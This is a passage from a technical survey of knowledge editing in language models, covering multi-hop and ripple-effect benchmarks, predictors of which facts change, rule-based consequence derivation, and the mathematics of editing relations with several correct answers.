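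ROME scored below 1 percent on the 6,334 compatible instances with Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, while MEND mostly scored between 7 and 13 percent. The smallest test involved 100 edited instances, and ROME begins to damage a model well before 100 successive edits. These scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a model can use a single ROME edit to answer a multi-hop question.

The repaired dataset is still narrow, with the same 37 relations. Some developers have also trained parts of their systems on MQuAKE-CF instances outside the 3,000 used for testing. Zhong, Lu and colleagues warn that this may give those systems an advantage that would not extend to other data.

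### Right answers by the wrong route

Multi-hop accuracy measures only the final answer, which a model can get right by luck. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a model is asked which continent Lionel Messi's football club is in. It correctly answers Europe by combining an outdated fact with one that does not exist.

They therefore proposed hop-wise accuracy, which requires the model to break the question into smaller ones and answer each in turn. The software extracts the intermediate answers and compares them with the chain that is correct after the edit. The model succeeds only if the whole chain matches. In the *WALL-E* instance, it would have to give Watt, the University of Glasgow and Beijing, in that order.

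Scores fall sharply under this stricter measure. These are the results for Llama 2 7B on MQuAKE-CF-3k, with one instance edited at a time:

| Method | Multi-hop accuracy | Hop-wise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 13.1% | 5.4% |
| MEMIT | 15.0% | 6.4% |
| MeLLo | 33.6% | 9.9% |

More than half of the correct answers came with a reasoning chain that did not match the expected one. The most extreme case was MeLLo on MQuAKE-T, where Llama 2 7B scored 97.7 percent on final answers and 0.2 percent on hop-wise accuracy. Gu and colleagues read the output and found that the model answered most questions through shortcuts.

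The measure applies only when a model writes its steps in a form that software can read, so it can't assess a model that answers directly. A model that skips a step fails, even if it got the answer from the right facts.

### Recent scores on the corrected data

Newer models and methods have not closed the gap. *CaKE* (2025) tested three locate-then-edit methods on MQuAKE-CF-3k-v2, using two instruction-tuned models. It also uses the term "hop-wise accuracy", but to mean the share of single steps that a model answers correctly when asked about each one separately, so the table calls this measure "single steps".

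| Model | Method | Single steps | Multi-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 78.4% | 28.6% |
| | ROME | 86.4% | 15.5% |
| | MEMIT | 74.0% | 10.0% |
| | AlphaEdit | 63.7% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | None | 72.8% | 39.5% |
| | ROME | 73.4% | 8.8% |
| | MEMIT | 83.4% | 9.6% |
| | AlphaEdit | 75.1% | 10.5% |

Unlike GPT-J, these models lacked some of the facts in the chains before editing, because MQuAKE's facts were selected for GPT-J. These gaps explain some of the failures, but they can't explain the results for Qwen2.5, where MEMIT raised single-step accuracy by more than 10 points while multi-hop accuracy fell by 30 points.

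AlphaEdit protects unrelated facts better than MEMIT, but that doesn't seem to help edited models answer multi-hop questions. Zhao and colleagues found the same on older models. On GPT-2 XL, multi-hop accuracy was 9.5 percent with AlphaEdit and 8.5 percent with MEMIT.

Some papers report results on the same data using a looser measure. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) applies CounterFact's standard to multi-hop questions, so the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. These results therefore can't be compared with multi-hop accuracy.

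The standard score combines two kinds of question that methods handle very differently. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, separated them for two-hop chains in the corrected subset. In the first kind, the edit changes the last hop, so the answer is the newly inserted object. In the second kind, the edit changes the first hop, so the new object is the bridge entity and the answer is a fact about that entity already stored in the model, as in the question about the Prime Minister's spouse. Of the 300 test cases for Qwen2.5 7B, 241 were of the first kind.

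AlphaEdit's overall accuracy was between 10 and 19 percent on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. But it scored between 46 and 53 percent when the new object was the bridge entity, close to the 51 to 54 percent that the unedited models achieved on the original versions of these chains. Its failures were concentrated in questions where the edited subject was the unnamed bridge, like the University of Glasgow in the *WALL-E* instance. On these questions it scored between 2 and 12 percent.

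Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact and some paraphrases showed the opposite pattern. It scored between 81 and 89 percent when the answer was the inserted object, but only about 30 percent when that object was the bridge entity. Because the first kind of question is so common in the dataset, fine-tuning's overall score was 67 to 71 percent, far higher than AlphaEdit's. AlphaEdit was clearly better on questions like the one about the Prime Minister's spouse.

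## Facts that follow from an edit

Facts can depend on an edit in ways other than through a chain of hops. If an edit gives Prince a new brother, then Prince is also that man's brother, and the change should hold when a question uses Prince's full name. RippleEdits, a benchmark Cohen and colleagues released in 2023, tests several such consequences of an edit, along with facts that the edit should not change.

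### Six tests of one edit

Cohen and colleagues say RippleEdits contains 5,000 edits, but the three subsets they list total 4,000. Half of the 4,000 are true facts that entered Wikidata after July 2022, which the researchers assumed the tested models had not seen. To create the other half, which are false, they took 1,000 facts about random subjects and 1,000 about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages, and replaced each object with another of the same type, such as Paris with London as the capital of France. Hand-written rules and templates for 54 relations then produced about 19 to 27 test questions per edit, all within two hops of the edited fact.

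The edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe Prince's brother illustrates five of the six criteria:

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, because "sibling" works in both directions |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
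| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

The sixth, preservation, checks that Prince keeps his existing siblings.

The new object is the bridge entity in Compositionality I and the answer in Compositionality II. The two tests match the two kinds of chain that Shi separated in MQuAKE.

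Relation specificity is a harder test than CounterFact's neighbour test because its questions are about the edited subject itself. ROME and MEMIT address a fact by its subject key, so their edits are most likely to damage other facts about the same subject.

### What the edited models answered

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had succeeded and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so a failure is unlikely to come from a missing fact. A model passed if the right object, under any of its names, appeared in the next 20 tokens it generated.

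The paper compares ROME, MEMIT and MEND with in-context editing, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact before the question in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". The scores below are averages over the three subsets. The first three columns are for GPT-2 XL and the last is for GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

| Criterion | MEND | ROME | MEMIT | In-context editing (GPT-3) |
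|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% | 44.4% |
| Compositionality I | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% | 89.8% |
| Compositionality II | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% | 82.2% |
| Relation specificity | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% | 85.6% |

GPT-3's size explains some of its lead, but in-context editing also scored highest when the methods were compared on the same model. With LLaMA 7B and the random subset, it averaged 82.5 percent over the six criteria, against 48.7 percent for ROME. Subject aliasing was easy for every method, with scores of at least 86.8 percent in all settings.

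After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL got about 62 percent of the relation specificity questions wrong, although it had answered them correctly before and the edit did not change the correct answers.

Logical generalization depended heavily on how popular the subject was. ROME scored 53.8 percent on GPT-J for random subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on each edit. ROME's average score rose with model size, from a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion.

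When an edited model fails a dependent question, it usually doesn't give the old answer, which it would keep giving if the edit had simply failed to spread. Cohen and colleagues labelled 200 failures for each combination of three models and two methods, and the old answer accounted for at most 32 percent of them. With ROME on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5 percent of failures, avoided answering with text such as "unknown" or "a mystery" in 45 percent, and produced a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5 percent. With in-context editing, evasive answers rose to 71 percent.

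Declining to answer also helps explain GPT-3's weak logical generalization. In a separate sample of 100 such questions, GPT-3 declined to answer 49 percent, compared with 28 percent for LLaMA. The scoring counts these replies as failures, though "unknown" is sometimes a defensible answer to a question about an imaginary world.

### Positive and negative ripple rates

A method can change many dependent facts correctly and still ruin others that should have stayed the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (JNO) measures the two outcomes separately. For each edit, its authors list a set $C_c$ of facts that should change and a set $C_s$ of facts that should not. With $f$ for the original model and $f^+$ for the edited one, the positive and negative ripple rates are

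$$PRR = \frac{1}{|C_c|}\sum_{i \in C_c} \mathbf{1}\big[f^+(s_i, r_i) = o_i^*\big]$$

$$NRR = \frac{1}{|C_s|}\sum_{j \in C_s} \mathbf{1}\big[f(s_j, r_j) = o_j \ \text{and}\ f^+(s_j, r_j) \neq o_j\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The positive rate is the share of dependent facts that the edited model gets right, so it should be high. The negative rate is the share of other facts that the model knew before the edit and gets wrong after it, so it should be low.

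The researchers applied edits from RippleEdits to GPT-J with five methods. Besides the familiar ones, they tested PMET, another locate-then-edit method, and GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph (a network of triples) to help an edit spread to related facts.

| Method | Positive ripple rate | Negative ripple rate |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
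| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 64.7% |

Either column would be misleading on its own. An unedited model changes no facts, so it would have a perfect negative rate of zero but would almost always fail on the positive rate. AlphaEdit did about 6 points better than ROME on the positive rate, but it also damaged about 5 points more of the facts that should have stayed the same. Only GLAME did better than ROME on both rates.

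The average negative rate understates the damage because its denominator includes facts that GPT-J already got wrong before the edits, which an edit cannot break. If GPT-J had gotten 80 percent of the facts in $C_s$ right before the edits, for example, a rate of 64.7 percent would mean that the edits broke 81 percent of those.

AlphaEdit's figure is high even though the method is designed to protect old facts, because it protects only the outputs for other keys. Facts about the edited subject share that subject's key, and a matrix cannot return both the old output and the new one for the same key.

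These rates are not comparable with the scores in the RippleEdits table because JNO takes its edits from that benchmark but generates the surrounding facts with its own rules and prompts.

### What predicts which facts change

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a way to tell before an edit which dependent facts will change with it. They compared gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability shows how much that probability would rise or fall with a small increase in each of the model's parameters. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine between the gradients for two facts $x$ and $y$:

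$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

Here $q$ is a question, $a$ its answer and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The idea follows from a standard approximation. Suppose an editor moves the parameters a small step $\varepsilon$ along the gradient for $x$. The probability of the answer to $y$ then changes by about

$$\varepsilon\, \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x) \cdot \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)$$

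If the gradients point the same way, both answers become more likely, but if they are at right angles, the probability of the second answer hardly changes. ROME and MEMIT don't take this kind of gradient step, so only an experiment could show whether the measure works for them.

Qin and colleagues used both methods to edit GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B on RippleEdits. GradSim correlated with success on the dependent facts (Pearson's r up to 0.85) for the four criteria on which facts should change. They found no significant correlation for relation specificity and preservation, so GradSim does little to predict damage to facts that should stay the same.

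A high GradSim also doesn't mean that a fact will change correctly. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the plain and negated sentences were very similar, and the probabilities of "Syria" after the two sentences rose almost together. When the question was what language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to output "Syria" again instead of the expected "Arabic". On such questions, the newly inserted object had a higher GradSim than the expected answer.

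Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, replaced gradients with the model's internal vectors. They use "ripple effect" for unintended changes, including changes to facts with no logical link to the edit. Their measure, CLaRE, is

$$\text{CLaRE}(i, j) = \cos\big(h_i^{L},\ h_j^{L}\big)$$

where $h^L$ is the running vector at the last token of a fact's subject, after the last of the layers that causal tracing picks out. Computing it takes one partial run of the model per fact. The authors call a high value "entanglement", meaning that the model represents the two facts in similar ways.

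CLaRE was tested on three models, using 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and an unedited one for each, to see how well it predicted how far the model's output for the unedited fact moved. Across five editors and two measures of movement, the rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.92 for CLaRE and between 0.31 and 0.69 for GradSim. CLaRE's high correlation makes sense because it uses a vector from close to where ROME and MEMIT compute the subject key, and the similarity between keys determines how much of an update another fact receives.

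The correlations may be high partly because Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of movement, which tends to produce higher correlations than random pairs would. They also measured only the size of each change, so a fact that the edit corrupted counts the same as one that changed correctly. CLaRE could not tell these apart for facts about the same subject, because the vector at "Prince" is likely to be nearly the same whether a question asks about his brother or his mother.

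Results from the JNO paper are consistent with this. Edits damaged more of the facts that should have stayed the same when their keys were close to the edited fact's key. Dependent facts changed correctly most often when their keys were moderately close to it. Very close keys could reduce correct changes, apparently because neighbouring facts needed different new objects. Similarity inside the model therefore predicts which facts change, and that similarity need not match the logical relations between facts.

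### Deriving the consequences by rule

Cohen and colleagues wrote their logical rules by hand. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*. They took questions from MQuAKE and another editing dataset, MLaKE, and used DBpedia, a database based on Wikipedia, to collect triples about the people and things the questions mentioned. A program called AMIE3 then searched the triples for regularities to use as rules, and a language model turned these rules into questions.

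The reported gap between edited facts and facts that the edits entail is as large as 24 percent. That figure comes from fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on MLaKE. The model scored 24.6 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answer on the edited facts, and 0.45 on the rule-based questions about entailed facts.

This is weak evidence that edits fail to spread, because the edits themselves rarely produced the right words. The best score on edited facts in the study was 24.6, and neither ROME nor fine-tuning produced any exact matches on the edited facts from MQuAKE.

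Some of the rules aren't entailments either. Under one rule, spouses share a citizenship, so an edit that makes the British actress Valerie Hobson Australian should make her husband Australian too. Many couples have different citizenships, so a model that leaves the husband British has made no logical error. Another rule connects two entries because they have the same thumbnail picture. The question generated from it is about Carl Sagan's occupation, which has nothing to do with thumbnails.

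The results for a third method, Knowledge Neurons, add to the doubt. It scored 1.3 on the edited facts from MLaKE and 14.3 on the supposedly entailed ones. GPT-2 XL probably answered the entailed questions from what it had learned before the edits, since a method that has not installed a fact can hardly have taught the model what follows from it. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues, however, see the result as a sign of good generalization.

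Rules can help make edits as well as test them. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses rules to work out the consequences of an edit, then inserts those as further edits. In the paper's example, an edit makes Carol the father of Alice. One rule is that a person's mother is the father's spouse. ChainEdit asks the model to complete "The spouse of Carol is", gets "Mary", and adds the triple (Alice, mother, Mary) to the batch. An ordinary editor such as MEMIT then inserts both facts.

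The effect on Llama 3 8B Instruct, on the popular subset of RippleEdits, was large but narrow:

| Test | MEMIT | MEMIT with ChainEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the edited fact | 99.8% | 90.0% |
| Logical generalization | 18.6% | 58.7% |
| Compositionality (I and II combined) | 34.3% | 37.4% |
| Subject aliasing | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Relation specificity | 38.0% | 41.9% |

Logical generalization tripled because many of the tested facts were now edits themselves. The two-hop questions, which the rules mostly do not cover, barely improved. Recall dropped because MEMIT works poorly when a batch contains several facts about the same subject. With MEMIT-Merge, a version that handles this case, recall was 98.2 percent and logical generalization was 61.5 percent.

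Without ChainEdit, MEMIT-Merge scores low on logical generalization even when the model knows the intermediate facts. Using only questions for which the model knew those facts, Dong and colleagues measured 19.5 percent for MEMIT-Merge alone and 71.0 percent with ChainEdit.

The method depends on having the right rules, since a bad one would write a falsehood into the weights. Dong and colleagues mined 3,120 candidate rules from Wikidata and kept about 180 after asking a language model how generally each one holds. With MEMIT-Merge, the filtered rules scored 60 percent on logical generalization, compared with 53 percent for an equally large set chosen by frequency alone. They mined rules for the relations in RippleEdits, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. They also warn that the number of extra edits could grow exponentially as the rule set expands.

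An earlier system, RULE-KE, has the same weakness. Cheng, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing*, add derived facts both to weight edits and to the stores of memory-based methods. They acknowledge that their mined rules do not always hold, and they discount each rule according to its estimated probability of being true.

The JNO paper's method plans the edits to dependent facts together with limits on damage to other facts. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 72.1 percent on logical generalization and 72.4 percent on relation specificity, compared with 62.7 and 55.6 percent for AlphaEdit combined with ChainEdit. It lost a little recall, partly because it refuses about 4 percent of edits as too risky.

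### When an edit does not settle what follows

Even a good rule may not determine which fact should change. For example, siblings normally have the same father. If an edit makes Carminowe the brother of Prince, this rule could change Prince's father to match Carminowe's, or Carminowe's father to match Prince's. Dong and colleagues include both updates for such rules and let the user choose.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this difficulty is widespread. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country, and the edit does not determine which. Similarly, if the British Prime Minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, we could not infer the new address. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to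 the actual one, but people often cannot say which world that is. If an edit is as drastic as making the moon out of cheese, they can hardly begin to list the consequences.

Many consequences of an edit are also only probable. If biologists discover a new species and classify it as a vertebrate, the chance that it is venomous changes, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. Hase and colleagues add that the right conclusion depends on what else the model takes to be true, which editing benchmarks do not check.

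The objection applies to several examples in this literature. Becoming a Syrian citizen would not make DiCaprio speak Arabic, so "English" remains a reasonable answer to the language question. RippleEdits seems inconsistent about Prince's family. Cohen and colleagues describe a rule that gives a person the same mother as their new sibling, yet their example of relation specificity requires Prince's mother to stay the same. They checked 200 test questions and found all of them sound, but they checked only that the types matched, so that no question asked for the capital of a person, and not whether the expected answer followed from the edit.

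Debatable answer keys do not fully explain the low scores. The objection hardly applies to Compositionality II. If Prince founded Paisley Park Records and Carminowe is Prince's brother, then Carminowe must be a brother of the label's founder. ROME and MEMIT still scored below 40 percent on these questions with GPT-2 XL. The objection also applies less to the benchmark's true edits, because for them the actual world determines what else is true.

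Hase and colleagues built an artificial world to get around the problem. They generated a body of text in which some facts make others more likely, such as a person's university and occupation, and trained a small transformer with 83 million parameters on it from scratch. Because they knew the statistics of this world, they could calculate how strongly an ideal reasoner should believe each dependent fact after an edit:

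$$p(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\; p(o_u \mid s, r_u)$$

In this example, $o_u$ ranges over the universities that person $s$ might have attended, and $o_d$ is an occupation. If an edit makes it 95 percent likely that the person attended a particular university, and 60 percent of its graduates are politicians, that university contributes 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 to the probability that the person is a politician.

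Hase and colleagues edited the model by fine-tuning it with a rank-one weight change. The model then gave the new fact every time, but when the edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, it gave the new answer only 1 percent of the time. The correct answers are certain in this test, so the failure is real. However, the model had memorised its facts without learning what "and", "or" and "not" mean, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better.

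## Relations with several correct answers

If an edit makes Nicholas Carminowe a brother of Prince, he could either replace Prince's sister, Tyka Nelson, in the model's answers about Prince's siblings or be listed alongside her. The edit request usually doesn't specify which.

### Replacing, adding and deleting

A set edit $(s, r, O \rightarrow O')$ removes this ambiguity because it gives the whole new list. Cheng and colleagues write the added, deleted and retained objects as

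$$O_{add} = O' \setminus O, \qquad O_{del} = O \setminus O', \qquad O_{ret} = O \cap O'$$

where the backslash means "except those in". The table applies this to Microsoft's managers, who start as John, Smith and Dave. Its first three rows are simple requests, and the last is CompKE's own edit.

| Request | New list | Added | Deleted | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace John with Eden | Smith, Dave, Eden | Eden | John | Smith, Dave |
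| Add Eden | John, Smith, Dave, Eden | Eden | none | John, Smith, Dave |
| Delete John | Smith, Dave | none | John | Smith, Dave |
| CompKE's edit | Smith, Eden, Keyes | Eden, Keyes | John, Dave | Smith |

ROME can't distinguish the first two requests because its input is the same for both: the subject, a prompt about Microsoft's managers, and the new object (Eden). The third request lacks the new object that ROME needs.

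The notation also affects what counts as a conflict. Two different new lists for the same subject and relation contradict each other, so Cheng and colleagues keep only one of them. Two edits that each give a single object may both be correct, but some systems still treat them as a conflict. For example, *CollabEdit* (2024), which merges edits from several users, proposes keeping only one of the two, such as the one that arrived first.

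Standard datasets rarely include such cases. In *SetKE*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) counted facts that share elements with other facts in the same dataset. They conclude that overlap is widespread, but most of it is between facts that have the same relation and object but different subjects, which causes no conflict at the subject key. Only 315 of 10,000 facts in CounterFact and 28 of 9,218 in MQuAKE-CF shared both subject and relation with another fact.

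### Two objects at one subject key

MEMIT's definition of a valid batch excludes two objects for the same subject and relation, but its formula shows what would happen if a user included them anyway. Let $k$ be the subject key and $r_1$ the gap between the output that the first object needs and the current output. Define

$$a = k^T C_0^{-1} k$$

This number is large when the key points in a direction that is rare in ordinary text. For a single edit, MEMIT's weight change is $\Delta = r_1k^T(C_0 + kk^T)^{-1}$. A standard identity for inverting such a matrix (the Sherman–Morrison formula) then gives

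$$\Delta k = \frac{a}{1+a}\, r_1$$

Now add a second object, with gap $r_2$. The key is the same, so $KK^T$ becomes $2kk^T$ and $RK^T$ becomes $(r_1 + r_2)k^T$. The result is

$$\Delta k = \frac{a}{1+2a}\,(r_1 + r_2)$$

With $a = 9$, a single edit makes 90 percent of its intended change. Two edits made together each make 47 percent (9/19), and edits for three objects each make 32 percent. With two edits, the stored value is a blend of about 47 percent of the first target, 47 percent of the second and 5 percent of the old output. Any part that the two changes share reaches 95 percent of full strength. For example, if both targets suppress an old answer in the same way, that answer is suppressed almost fully, while each new answer gets about half its intended support.

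These figures are calculated from the formula, not taken from a reported experiment. They are also not enough to predict the model's output, because later layers may still turn a blended vector into a sensible answer.

The closest experiment used MEMIT to insert several facts about one subject but with different relations. *MEMIT-Merge* used 100 invented facts about a man called John Smith, and the same facts spread over 100 different people. Batch size made almost no difference when the facts were about different people, but when they were all about John Smith, success dropped sharply at two facts per batch and was below 50 percent at ten. With all 100 facts in one batch, GPT-J recalled 27 percent of those about John Smith and 100 percent of those about different people. Fine-tuning, which does not use a subject key, showed no such drop.

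As a remedy, MEMIT-Merge searches for one value that serves all the facts about a subject. This raised GPT-J's recall of the 100 facts to 51 percent. When the relations differ, later layers can use the rest of the prompt to choose between the objects. Two siblings of the same person share a prompt, so their probabilities compete. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two answers, the search minimises $-\log p_1 - \log p_2$, which is lowest when each probability is one half. That would be reasonable for a list, but a search for a single object is meant to bring that object's probability close to one.

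### One object after another

Applying ROME twice to the same key simply overwrites the first object. Write $u$ for $C^{-1}k$, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the values that the two objects need. The first edit produces a matrix $W_1$ with $W_1k = v_1$. The second then gives

$$W_2 = W_1 + \frac{(v_2 - v_1)\,u^T}{u^Tk} = W + \frac{(v_2 - Wk)\,u^T}{u^Tk}$$

The first value cancels out, so the final matrix is the one ROME would have produced by writing $v_2$ directly into the original matrix. The first edit can still affect the result only through the search for $v_2$, which ROME runs on the edited model, and that search does not reward keeping the first object.

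Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, tested pairs of edits that changed the same fact twice. After two ROME edits to GPT-J, the second object was more likely than the first in 99.8 percent of cases, and the first object's probability was 94 percent lower than after the first edit. With MEMIT, the fall was 89 percent in GPT-J but only 32 percent in GPT-2 XL. Li and colleagues count a large fall as a success, which is right when the old answer is no longer correct, as with a Prime Minister who has left office. But if a user entered Prince's siblings one by one, the model would lose each correct answer when the user added the next.

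### The whole list as one target

Another option is to make the whole list the target, as if "Smith, Eden, Keyes" were a single object. The probability of this string is a product:

$$P(\text{Smith}) \times P(\text{Eden} \mid \text{Smith}) \times P(\text{Keyes} \mid \text{Smith, Eden})$$

The search therefore makes Smith likely as the first answer, Eden likely after Smith, and Keyes likely after both, but it does not directly make Eden likely as a first answer. A model edited this way could recite the list and still fail a question that needs only one of the later names, though this is an inference from the objective rather than a test result.

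Wei and colleagues compared two approaches to editing relations with several objects in GPT-J, either treating the objects one by one or joining them into a string. They made 7,500 edits with EditSet, their dataset of relations with at least three objects each.

| Method | Recall, one by one | Recall, joined | Paraphrases, one by one | Paraphrases, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 51.6% | 44.5% | 39.9% | 37.2% |
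| MEND | 91.3% | 67.6% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| MEMIT | 67.5% | 82.3% | 56.0% | 64.0% |
| ROME | 80.5% | 85.9% | 79.9% | 82.6% |
| SetKE | 90.1% | 89.4% | 90.8% | 68.7% |

Joining the objects helped ROME and MEMIT, which write to a subject key, but hurt fine-tuning and MEND. This fits the diagnosis that separate targets overwrite one another at a shared key. However, joining the objects also lowered MEMIT's score on unrelated facts from 47.7 to 40.3 percent. ROME's lead over MEMIT is surprising, because Meng and colleagues found that MEMIT did better after 10,000 edits to the same model.

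Wei and colleagues' method, SetKE, treats the targets as an unordered set. It pairs each target object with one of the model's predictions, choosing the pairing with the highest total probability. It then searches for a single value that makes all the paired objects more likely, and writes that value with MEMIT's formula. Every method they tested did worse as the number of objects per relation grew, but SetKE declined less than ROME and MEMIT.

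### How an unedited model lists its answers

Knowing how a model produces a list of answers helps in judging what an edit does to that list. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied how two unedited models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, produce such lists. They asked the models for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and analysed only the cases where all three answers were correct. These cases made up about 70 percent of the countries but less than 15 percent of the artists and actors.

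Yan and Jia found that a model listing several correct answers retrieves all of them at every step and then suppresses those it has already given. They translated the output of each layer into scores for possible next words. In the middle layers, attention copies information about the subject to the last token of the text. From those layers on, MLPs raise the scores of all three answers, whether or not the model has already written them. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answers lowers their scores, and MLPs strengthen this effect. The remaining candidate with the highest score becomes the next item.

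Both the subject and the earlier answers affect the next answer. When the researchers added noise to either one, restoring the right internal vectors changed the probability of the next answer by around 55 percentage points.

This suggests two possible outcomes for an edit that promotes only one object. If the model still promotes the other objects, it writes the new one first, then suppresses it and lists the old ones, even though they have become much less likely as a first answer. But if the new value replaces the information that later MLPs use to promote the old objects, suppressing the new one will not bring them back. Yan and Jia did not study edited models, so their work doesn't show which of these happens.

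### Do the old answers survive?

Ma, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models*, measured how an edit that adds an answer to a list affects the answers already on it. One example adds China to the countries that have hosted the Winter Olympics, which should leave France, the United States and South Korea on the list. Their benchmark, PEAK, has 1,962 invented additions and 993 real ones.

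Their forgetting score combines two kinds of damage. The first, $RFF$, is roughly the share of old correct answers that are now less likely than the likeliest of a set of wrong answers. The second, $CPC$, is the average probability of the old answers after the edit divided by their average before it. The score is

$$AFF = 1 - (1 - RFF)\times\min(1, CPC)$$

If 40 percent of the old answers fall below a wrong one and the average probability halves, the score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 percent. A score of 70 percent therefore doesn't mean the model has forgotten 70 percent of the list.

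The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on the invented additions, using wrong answers closely related to the new object. In the third column, Ma and colleagues gave each method all the correct answers as targets. The last column adds their repair, APP, which penalises an edit if old answers become less likely, wrong answers become more likely, or the gap between the two groups is too small.

| Method | Recall of the new answer | Forgetting, new answer only | Forgetting, all answers as targets | Forgetting, with APP |
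|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.3% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 68.4% |
| MEND | 95.2% | 35.4% | 33.9% | 32.6% |
| MEMIT | 100.0% | 94.3% | 48.1% | 38.8% |
| ROME | 99.7% | 93.1% | 50.3% | 43.1% |

Giving ROME and MEMIT the full list removed almost half of the forgetting, so much of it came from targeting a single object. MEND caused the least forgetting, but it preserved only 47.5 percent of unrelated facts, compared with 94.4 percent for ROME.

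Li and colleagues found similar damage when they replaced one correct object with a wrong one and then edited the correct object back in. An ideal editor would restore the original probabilities. After both edits with ROME on GPT-J, 67 to 79 percent of the other correct objects were less likely than before. For MEMIT, the range was 57 to 72 percent. Using several correct objects as the target reduced MEMIT's range to 2 to 4 percent, but its edit success rate on the harder half of the data fell from 99.7 to 80.3 percent.

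Both studies measure probabilities, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge can differ from what a model writes. Even if an edit shifts most of an old object's probability to a new one, a model listing several answers may still write the old object right after the new one.

The preservation test in RippleEdits checks the model's written answer. Cohen and colleagues word the question to exclude the new object, as in "The award received by [person] which is not [new award] is". For Prince, the question would ask for a sibling who is not Nicholas Carminowe. Naming the new object may help the model suppress it, if the model suppresses objects named in the question as it does answers it has already given.

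With MEMIT, GPT-2 XL scored 100 percent on recent facts and popular subjects but 20 percent on random subjects. With in-context editing, GPT-3 scored 100 percent on all three subsets. GPT-2 XL's average score across ROME, MEMIT and MEND was also higher on popular subjects than on random ones.

These scores are less reassuring than they look. A model passes if its answer contains any one of the old objects, so it could lose nine out of ten and still pass. The benchmark also has only about one preservation question for every two edits.

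A later test was much less favourable. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* reports a measure labelled FF for the popular subset, which appears to be the same preservation test:

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 32.2% | 34.2% | 36.1% |
| MEMIT | 31.4% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 28.7% | 33.2% | 41.4% |
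| GLAME | 46.9% | 43.5% | 48.4% |
| JNO | 61.8% | 60.1% | 63.8% |

Differences between the experiments probably explain much of the gap. Cohen and colleagues tested single edits that had succeeded. The JNO study made 839 edits in successive batches of ten, added related facts to each, and included failed edits in the scores. So old answers may survive one addition fairly often but still disappear as edits accumulate.

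### Deleting an answer

Deletion is harder to express as an edit, because ROME and MEMIT work by making some object more likely. To remove John from Microsoft's managers, a user could make Smith and Dave the targets, but that would lower John's probability only indirectly. A user could in principle use APP's penalties for deletion by listing John among the wrong answers. PEAK contains only additions, so it does not test deletion.

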